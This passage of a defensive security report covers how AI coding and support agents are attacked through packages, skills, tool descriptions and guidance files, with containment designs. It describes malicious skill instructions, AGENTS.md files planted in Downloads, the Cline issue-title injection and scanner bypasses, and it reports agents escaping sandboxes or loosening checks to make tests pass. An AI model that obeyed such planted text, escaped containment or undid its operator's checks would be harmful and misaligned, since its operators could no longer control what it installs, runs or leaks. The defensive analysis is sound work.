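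In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm identified a package's trusted repository by name and didn't check the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package without stealing a credential.

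Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. GitHub has already retired some heavily used names, and Bloom says it excluded those from its count. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages, and nobody knows whether criminals have used the attack.

A malicious release published this way would have had valid provenance, with a genuine signature and a record that correctly identified the attacker's repository. The mistake was in how npm decided which repository to trust. Comparing repository names might not have exposed the attack, because the attacker would have been using the old name.

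Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. A Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody has used it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not make clear in its statement to Zorz whether the change also covers configurations that maintainers had already used.

### Inventories and malware scanning

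A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions in a program or container image. It is most useful after an attack. For example, an operator who never chose to install LiteLLM can search the inventory to find out whether it was installed as a dependency of another package.

Operators also compare inventories with lists of known flaws, but those lists are often years behind. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw. An inventory can list the correct name and version of a new malicious release and still show no sign of danger until someone reports the release.

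Malware scanners examine the code itself. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. Telling the two apart is difficult because they use the same system functions. For example, a build tool and a backdoor may both run shell commands.

| Scanner | Malicious versions detected | Harmless packages wrongly flagged |
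|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | 98.7% | 6,234 of 7,288 |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 108 of 7,288 |

Packj flags packages that use sensitive functions, so it also flags most harmless packages. IntelGuard gives a language model examples of known malware to compare with the package's code, and it had the best overall balance of the tools tested.

Even IntelGuard's 1.5% false alarm rate would be a problem on a real registry, where malware is rare. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scan of 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in 1,000. At that frequency, a scanner with IntelGuard's error rates would find about nine malicious packages in 10,000 and raise about 150 false alarms. The false alarm rate might be lower in practice, since Guo and colleagues used popular packages, which tend to cause more false alarms. The detector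 in the 37-day study was tuned to raise few alarms, and only two a day were false.

Attackers have also had little reason to disguise their code. About 80% of the malicious versions that Guo and colleagues collected used no evasion technique, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. GitHub has begun to add such scanning for publishers who use npm's optional staging system, where a maintainer approves each release. Maintainers can approve a staged package only after the malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). If scanning becomes routine, more attackers will probably disguise their code, and detection rates may fall.

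### Install scripts and private mirrors

Turning off install scripts stops packages from using them to run code during installation. Version 12 of npm does this by default, according to GitHub (2026), and lets developers approve individual scripts. This should block many attacks while disrupting few packages. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 81.6% of malicious versions had an install script, while research they cite found such scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages.

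GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* calls turning off install scripts the most effective defence and says it completely blocks attacks that use these scripts. But malicious code in the package can still run when a program loads it. An agent that installs a package and immediately runs the project's tests may therefore gain only a few seconds of protection. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes a way for packages fetched directly from Git repositories to run code even with scripts turned off. npm 12 blocks these packages by default.

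A private mirror is a company's own copy of selected packages. If developers and agents can install only from the mirror, staff can approve new packages and versions in one place. A mirror that copies everything automatically skips this approval and may keep malware after the public registry has removed it. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious npm versions from mirrors after npm had stopped serving them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a 2026 study of Python malware, found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors. Larkfield would therefore need to delete bad releases from its mirror as well as approve good ones.

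### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the package manager ignore releases younger than a set age. This gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware. PyPI's guidance uses three days as its example.

In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI quarantined the malicious versions at least 69 hours before an installer with a three-day wait would have accepted them. PyPI also gives the exposure time for Telnyx, another Python package that attackers compromised after the Trivy theft. The times for axios come from its maintainer's account, reported in VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*.

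| Malicious release | Time available | Time left in a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | 69 hours 28 minutes |
| axios, first malicious version | 2 hours 54 minutes | 69 hours 6 minutes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | 68 hours 18 minutes |
| Longest known time in Santos-Grueiro's 12 attacks | 2.5 days | 12 hours |

The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied had a median time to removal of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting three days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown.

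Waiting works especially well against these attacks because they involved existing packages, whose users and maintainers may notice a strange release quickly. In Santos-Grueiro's larger collection of 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76% had a public advisory within a day of release and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed the malware, so waiting may protect better than these figures suggest. However, some malware goes undetected for much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024.

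Waiting also depends on someone else finding the attack, as Willison points out. Researchers can scan new releases without installing them for real work, but users also sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM. If every user had waited, some of those reports might have come later.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (August 2026) reported on a dispute about whether delays or signatures protect better. Of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases, a one-day wait stopped 36 and pnpm's provenance rule stopped 17. The rule flagged all five that the wait missed, so the two together would have stopped all 41. That result may not last, because attackers can add provenance or delay the malicious behaviour.

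Few projects had adopted waiting periods by early 2026. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. By the end of April, 135 had set a waiting period, most often seven days. Dependabot now waits three days by default. pnpm 11 introduced a default wait of one day, but according to Santos-Grueiro it installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements. Recent versions enforce the wait strictly when users set it themselves.

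### Exceptions for urgent fixes

A waiting period can leave a server exposed when the new release fixes a serious flaw. Suppose a fix and a description of the flaw are published on Monday. Attackers can start writing an exploit immediately, while a server with a three-day wait keeps the vulnerable version until Thursday.

Update tools avoid this with an exception based on security advisories, which list the vulnerable versions and usually the first fixed one. If a project uses a vulnerable version, Dependabot proposes the fixed one without waiting. According to PyPI, Renovate, another update tool, does the same by default. Developers can also override the wait manually for a particular installation.

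The exception should depend on the advisory, not on the package's own release notes, because an attacker can describe malware as an urgent security fix. If maintainers publish a fix before the advisory exists, the tool treats it as an ordinary update and waits.

An exception should also be as narrow as possible, and Santos-Grueiro recommends naming the exact version. Under pnpm's provenance rule, a project that exempted the whole axios package to allow the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attackers' 0.30.4. Even so, 290 repositories exempted whole packages from the rule.

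Other checks can delay a fix too. On 29 April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, an npm package, fixed a vulnerability in three older version lines. They published one of the fixes by hand, and pnpm's provenance rule blocked it. The rule accepted the fix on 4 May, after they republished it through the approved build system, so users of the rule on that version line had to wait five days for it.

### What Larkfield's agent can undo

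Suppose Larkfield adopts these checks. Staff keep a lockfile with hashes, pull the container image by digest and approve packages for a private mirror. They turn off install scripts and set a seven-day wait, with an exception for security fixes. But Larkfield's agent can change the repository and install packages, so it can undo much of this while trying to fix a fault.

| Check | While staff choose the packages | If the agent can choose its own |
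|---|---|---|
| Lockfile and hashes | Every installation uses the files staff selected | Adding a package puts its hash in the lockfile, even if the file is malicious |
| Provenance | Staff can compare a release with earlier ones | A new malicious package can have genuine provenance from the attacker's own repository |
| Scripts turned off | Staff approve the few scripts the project needs | The agent can approve a script to fix a failed installation |
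| Waiting period | Most malicious updates disappear before Larkfield installs them | The agent can override the wait, or choose malware that an attacker published weeks ago |
| Private mirror | It offers only approved packages | The agent can download from the public registry, since Larkfield allows connections to any address |

The agent could do any of this without being under attack. If an approved version is missing a feature, installing a newer one may be the easiest way to make the tests pass. A hostile fault report could also recommend a package the attacker controls, and the checks would confirm that Larkfield had received exactly the package the agent requested.

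Larkfield can prevent this by letting the agent propose packages but not approve them. Staff would keep the lockfile and the installer's settings where the agent's account cannot change them, and network rules would limit package downloads to the private mirror. The agent could still run the project's tests with the approved packages. If it needed a new package, it would have to wait for a person to check the name, the publisher and the reason for adding it.

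That approval could become a burden if the agent installs packages often. According to Zorz, Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Approving each one would mean about 16 decisions every working day. Bloom sells security software, and its estimate comes from its customers' machines, so it may not apply to a small support team. The estimate probably also includes repeated installations of the same packages, which a mirror could serve without new approval.

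Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages that the npm flaw had left open to takeover. Adebayo does not say that the package contained malware. A person reviewing the installation could have found a familiar package with a valid signature and no known malicious code, and would have had little reason to refuse it.

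## Skills, tool servers and instruction files

Larkfield's package checks are designed for code, but agents also use components whose harmful part can be plain text. An operator who installs one may be installing a prompt injection. The attacker then doesn't need to send the agent a message, because the operator has put the text among the agent's instructions.

A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Its main file is SKILL.md. When the skill's description seems to fit the job, the agent loads the full instructions into its context. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill's scripts run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges.

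MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, may run on machines that someone else controls. The model reads every tool's description before choosing a tool, so a malicious description can influence the agent even if it never calls that tool.

Coding agents also read a guidance file from the folder they start in. Codex, Cursor and several others use AGENTS.md. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and, since September 2026, has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

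These files, unlike a fetched email, are meant to direct the agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's prompt. Even a model that tracked the source of every word would have reason to obey a malicious skill, because the operator installed it.

### Why code checks fit text poorly

Liu and colleagues could search scripts for known patterns, such as code that downloads and runs a file. This search was not enough for SKILL.md files because harmful instructions have no fixed form, so they added a language model to read the instructions. The model also checked for text that a person would probably miss, such as directions in comments or invisible characters.

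Whether an instruction is harmful also depends on the skill's purpose. A backup skill has to upload files, while a calculator does not. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes much of the risk to what a skill's text instructs a capable agent to do and to inaccurate descriptions of the bundled scripts.

The effect also depends on the agent, since one model may follow an instruction that another ignores. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) adds that the same skill can have different powers on different hosts, because the surrounding software determines which tools are available and where they run. A reviewer who tests a skill with one agent therefore learns only part of what it would do with another.

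Finally, a skill can direct the agent to a web page for further instructions. The page's owner can change those instructions at any time after a reviewer approves the skill, without changing the skill itself.

### The audits of ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. In early February 2026, publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Nobody reviewed the skills for security.

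Another security company, Koi (2026), checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video utilities and the like. Their documentation listed as a prerequisite a helper program that was actually malware hosted on other sites. OpenSourceMalware found that attackers published 386 malicious skills between 31 January and 2 February.

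Other audits produced very different rates:

| Audit | Skills examined | Method | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a researcher validated each finding | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Automated scan, with human review of hundreds of skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Comparison with a standard list of language-model risks | 49 "likely malicious" (1.9%) |
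| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two other registries | Pattern search, test runs, then human review | 157 (0.16%) |

Timing explains some of the variation, because one campaign could add hundreds of skills in a few days. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious also depend on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers that held fake credentials. Two researchers examined each of the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. This method would have missed any skill that matched none of the patterns or did nothing harmful within the 60-second limit, so the resulting estimate of 0.16% is probably too low. Snyk's finding that 13.4% of skills had a critical problem isn't a count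 of malicious skills alone, because it includes those whose authors carelessly left secrets in the files.

Most of these attacks used text to deliver ordinary malware. Snyk found malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed cases and prompt injection in 91%, though it counts disguised installation commands as injection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting. Conventional malware scanning therefore still has some value.

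None of the audits counted victims. They show what attackers published, not how many agents loaded the skills or lost data.

### Skills that change after installation

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a criminal campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by Vercel. On 2 July, the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a repository with a similar name. Copies of Paperclip's skills had appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless.

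On 11 July, the attacker put malicious setup instructions in a secondary document that the agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. The main skill files therefore still described legitimate tasks. An agent that followed the setup instructions would download a program that collected credentials and sent them to the attacker. The skills were among the registry's most popular that day. Zenity Labs reported them at the start of August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours.

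By then, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installations across the family of skills. This total can't be used as a count of victims because it includes repeated installations and those made while the skills were harmless, and it adds together installations of skills from the same repository. In its own tests, Zenity Labs saw the malware collect credentials, but it does not know how many people the malware affected.

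The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills remained available for about three weeks. A waiting period of several days would have stopped the packages but not the skills.

The security company AIR had demonstrated a similar weakness in a June experiment. AIR presented its skill as a way to build web pages with a Google design tool. It got the skill into a popular repository, where it appeared to have the repository's 36,000 GitHub stars, and advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe.

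The skill sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions. AIR controlled that page, which at first led to Google's real documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

AIR puts the total at about 26,000. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The weakness doesn't depend on the number, because the scanners checked the skill's files but not the page they linked to. *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (Antipov, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that load outside material.

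### Planted guidance and abandoned names

A guidance file can reach an agent even if nobody installs it. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The agent had started in the Downloads folder and was following an AGENTS.md file there. Nobody knew how the file had got into the folder.

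This was a real attempted attack, but Forever Security blocked it before the package's code ran, so no theft was confirmed. The company then showed in a laboratory that a web page could save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and that both Codex and Claude Code could be led to follow it. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). The file in the real attack could have arrived this way, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

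About half of Forever Security's customers had run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. KIberblick cautions that the company sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has checked its figures. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to obey guidance files. That seems too strong, since an agent could ask its user before following a guidance file that is new to a folder, although users might approve that prompt as readily as any other.

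On a server, Larkfield has a simpler remedy, which is to start its agent only in a folder where staff control the guidance files and to keep downloads elsewhere.

Documentation written in good faith can also become dangerous. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which describes their products or website for language models. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report on researchers who examined 8,265 such files on the sites of defence contractors and other large companies. In 120 of the files, each on a different site, the researchers found at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

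As an experiment, the researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted the researchers' server when they ran. Within an hour, the server received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more responses from corporate machines followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

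A scan for malicious wording would have found nothing, as with the abandoned package in Larkfield's setup guide. A private mirror of approved packages would have blocked the installation.

### The Cline incident

In the cases above, text or software that an operator trusts misleads an agent. The attack on Cline, outlined earlier, apparently ran the other way, from a stranger's text to an unauthorised software release. The order of events comes from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and from Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*:

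1. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up the agent that sorted issues, the public fault reports on GitHub, and let it run shell commands.
2. On 1 January, Khan privately reported the flaw to Cline. Several further messages over the next five weeks did not get the problem fixed.
3. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release process failed in ways that suggested tampering.
4. On 9 February, Khan published the findings. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
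5. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.
6. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

Cline had limited the sorting agent's GitHub permissions so that it could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. Three other separations were missing. Text from strangers went to an agent that could run commands. The agent's job shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the nightly release process, which held the publishing credentials. The credentials for nightly test releases could also publish production releases. Cline summarized this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell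 access".

The intrusion probably began with a prompt injection in the title of a public issue, but this is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to a particular issue. Khan only presumes that the person who published the release used this route, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the route as "reportedly" exploited.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, not a count of compromised machines. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data, but its users had received OpenClaw without asking for it.

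Cline now keeps caches out of any process that handles publishing credentials, and publishes to npm with short-lived credentials instead of stored tokens. A thief could not have used a short-lived credential eight days after Cline thought it had removed the danger. But malicious code inside the release process could still publish while that process was running, so keeping the release process separate from the sorting agent matters at least as much. Larkfield's agent also reads strangers' text and runs commands, so it should not share files or credentials with the process that publishes the company's software.

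### Registry scanning

After the February audits, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available between February and May. Two delivered malware the same way as ClawHavoc. Another escaped detection because its file size was inflated, which suggests that a registry should hold back any file it cannot fully scan.

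The other two contained schemes that a malware scanner is poorly suited to find. One was presented as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's server on each use, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that benefited its operator. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

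By June, ClawHub listed results from three scanners for most skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had covered (23,702 of 61,990). In *ClawHub Security Signals*, 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. Disagreement could be useful if each scanner caught a different danger, so Xiong and Zhang also compared the results with human judgement.

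Two experienced reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the scanners had caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills the reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, not only malware, and the estimate applies only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. The estimate therefore does not show how much malware the scanners miss across ClawHub.

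Snyk reports that its scanner caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills, with no false alarms among 100 popular ones. But Snyk based the scanner's rules on malicious skills it had already encountered, so this result is weak evidence of how well the scanner detects new attacks. In another test, *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. It found 262 previously undisclosed cases in three registries that claimed to have security checks.

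Scanning removes crude and repeated attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) warns that several scanners may agree because they all miss the same attacks. Attackers can also revise a skill until it passes. The Hacker News reports that the security company Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

### Fixed versions, permissions and review

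Pinning a skill's version would have protected anyone who had chosen the harmless Paperclip copy of 5 July, but not someone who first installed the skill after 11 July. It also would not have stopped AIR, which changed only the outside page. To cover that case, an operator has to copy the linked instructions into the skill, pin the version of both, and prevent the agent from fetching newer versions.

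Signatures have the same limits here as for packages. A signature from the Paperclip imitator would have been valid for the imitator's own account, so it would have helped only an operator who knew which publisher to expect. Deng and colleagues add that OpenClaw lets users turn off signature checks for plugins.

A skill could also declare the permissions it needs, such as access to the network or to credentials, as a phone app does, but hardly any skills do. Xiong and Zhang found 153,986 signs of such access in ClawHub's skills, and all but 450 came from matching patterns in the text, not from a formal declaration. A declaration also protects users only if the host enforces it. If a translation skill declares that it needs no network access, the host has to block the network while the agent uses the skill. This is difficult when the skill is only text, because the agent makes all the tool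 calls, and other instructions in its context may need the same tools.

The remaining option is to review instructions as carefully as code. Public registries offer little help, since nearly 78% of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment. Antipov recommends an internal catalogue of approved skills, with repeated checks of any outside pages those skills link to.

At Larkfield, staff could review every change to a skill, a tool description or AGENTS.md before the agent receives it. They would need to read the raw file, which shows hidden comments, in a program that also shows invisible characters. Each time the software connects to an MCP server, it could compare the server's tool descriptions with the approved text and refuse any that have changed.

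The agent's account should not be able to edit these files. *MalSkillBench* describes one skill that, once used, made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if nobody used the skill again. Other skills rewrote the agent's own prompt. Larkfield's agent can change anything in the repository, including its guidance file, so staff would have to move that file or make it read-only.

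A reviewer would probably notice a translation skill that requests the mailbox token, but is less likely to notice a problem with an ordinary setup step that names an abandoned package, unless they also check who owns the package's name.

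## Limiting what a misled agent can reach and how long damage lasts

Larkfield's staff may approve a malicious skill or package, and its agent may obey a hostile email. Containment means planning for these failures and limiting the damage they cause. Hardening protects the server from outsiders, whereas containment protects the company's data and accounts from the agent. Both use containers, firewalls and file permissions, but Larkfield's hardened server keeps the customer list and access tokens in the same container as the agent, and containment would move them out.

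Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which no defence in the model could have stopped the attack. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like an ordinary task but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have worked.

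More capable models also make containment more important. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes how good the leading models have become at getting through firewalls when they treat their instructions as legitimate. Willison therefore looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can supply all three. Larkfield's mailbox, for example, holds customers' correspondence, receives messages from strangers and sends replies.

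The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose an attacker emails Larkfield's agent an instruction to delete the company's code. The agent could do so even if Larkfield had closed every route by which data could reach an outsider.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes such harm into account. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

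- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Larkfield's agent has all three, and would still have them if it couldn't send anything out, because deleting code counts as a change. The rule therefore covers a danger that the trifecta misses.

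Meta gives examples of what an agent gives up under each choice. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details has to ask before it books anything. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms, but only in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems, but software filters what it reads by author, which excludes most outside material. An agent can also switch between these choices during a session, for instance by browsing first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

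Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe". An agent without access to private data can still do harm if hostile text can make it act. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule works only if the operator recognises every system that matters. Larkfield might consider its public help pages unimportant, but an attacker could get the agent to change the installation instructions there.

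The Rule of Two is also less useful against supply-chain attacks, which Meta did not design it for. A malicious package in Meta's internal coding agent could use the agent's access to production systems directly, without showing the model any text. Filtering what the model reads would not stop that code, but restricting access to data or outside communication would help, as long as the code cannot tamper with whatever enforces the restriction.

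Human approval is also an unreliable substitute for removing a property, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Sandboxes and egress control

Larkfield runs all its jobs in one container, so a single hostile email can expose data from all of them. A separate sandbox for each task would hold only what that task needs, and the software would delete it afterwards. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it uses a container whose files last only one session.

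Even running a separate virtual machine for each email is practical, because Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic. Another option, gVisor, handles most system calls itself so they never reach the host's kernel. It can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower, which could be a problem for an agent that runs tests.

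Larkfield also has to decide what to put in each sandbox. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of a code folder may contain passwords and keys, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. Larkfield would leave out the customer list and test with invented customers instead.

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, as the KICS attack showed, and agents sometimes escape. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped sandboxes to finish a task, without any attacker involved. But a good sandbox can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. Claude Code's sandbox, which limits where commands can write and blocks network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84%.

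Larkfield let its agent connect to any web address, and egress control would restrict it to approved ones. In Anthropic's design, the sandbox can connect only to a proxy outside it, which forwards requests only to approved destinations. Larkfield could approve the code repository, the private package mirror and the company that runs the model. Such a list would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending credentials to its lookalike domain.

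Stolen data has left through permitted destinations. Anthropic therefore advises operators to treat each approved address as permission to use every function available there. Its proxy now also checks that requests to Anthropic's services carry the session's own token. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program gives it, so operators who want stronger guarantees need one that decrypts and inspects requests.

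These controls take work and make the agent less flexible. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar notes that strict lists conflict with open-ended research, that every new service needs an entry, and that decryption can cause failures that are hard to diagnose. Operators can start by only recording traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. With a strict list, Larkfield's agent could no longer look up an unfamiliar error message on the web. A separate research agent without private data could look it up, but the message might contain a customer's details.

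### Credentials and tokens

The proxy can also hold the agent's credentials, so malware that searched the sandbox would find no token to steal. The agent sends a request without a token, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request.

The agent can still misuse a credential it never sees. If Larkfield's proxy adds a token to every request for the repository, it will also add one to a request that deletes code. McKerchar also warns that if the agent can choose the address, a poorly configured proxy may send the credential to the attacker. Larkfield should therefore tie each token to one service.

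In a stricter design, the agent only chooses a tool and fills in a few fields, and a separate program composes the network request. Larkfield could build a tool for replying to the current customer whose only field is the text of the reply. The program would take the recipient from the original email, and the agent would have no way to attach a file. Under this design the agent can do only what someone has built a tool for, so McKerchar recommends starting with the three to five most sensitive services.

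The proxy is an attractive target because it holds all the credentials. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM among the programs that can fill this role, and an operator who had installed one of the malicious versions would have exposed those credentials to the attackers' code. Home-made proxies are risky too, since Anthropic found that the flaws across its products were in the parts it had written itself, including a proxy, and not in established isolation software.

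Operators can also limit what each token allows and how long it works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends credentials that cover only the resources and operations a job needs and expire when the job is complete. It also recommends checking permissions at every request. A system that checks only at start-up may keep allowing requests it should now refuse.

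Malware can use a short-lived token immediately, so the token's scope matters too. Larkfield could issue a token that lets the agent propose changes to one repository but not accept them or delete anything. If the mail service can't issue a token for just one conversation, a program outside the sandbox can hold the full-access token and pass the agent only that conversation. For coding agents, Willison suggests credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

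### Separate agents and reversible actions

The two-model pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Operators can divide whole agents in the same way, and the Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Larkfield could use two agents:

1. A reading agent receives one customer's email and has no access to the code. It fills in a form with the affected feature, chosen from a list, the version number and the error code.
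2. A coding agent receives the form but not the email. It investigates the fault in its own sandbox, without access to mail, and prepares a fix.
3. The coding agent reports one of a few fixed results, such as "fix prepared" or "more information needed".
4. The reading agent uses that result to write a reply, which can go only to the customer who wrote in.

The form has to be narrow because an attacker's instructions could pass through a free-text field for describing the fault. Anthropic warns that dividing the work can make matters worse if the software trusts one agent's output more than an ordinary tool result. The attacker's text would then gain authority as it passed between agents. Larkfield's form would leave out useful details, such as the steps that led to a fault, so staff would have to handle complicated reports themselves.

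Some damage is reversible if the operator prepares for it. The coding agent could work on an overlay file system, which stores its changes separately from the original files so that staff can inspect them before applying or discarding them. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has a setting that lets it write to a folder but not delete files there. But an agent that can overwrite a file can still destroy its contents, so Larkfield also needs backups that the agent's credentials cannot change.

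The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Larkfield's staff would see few such requests, because the agent would normally have no reason to delete anything. None of these measures help after a theft, because a company cannot recall a stolen customer list the way it can restore deleted code.

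### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, uses fixed rules to restrict features that could send data to an attacker. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI first described it in February and was making it available to personal accounts by 5 June. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web and downloading files for analysis. Agent mode and deep research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources, are unavailable.

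Willison approves of this design because it doesn't depend on a model that an attacker might fool. But he also infers that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for people and organisations with sensitive data and says most users do not need it.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists several things it does not prevent:

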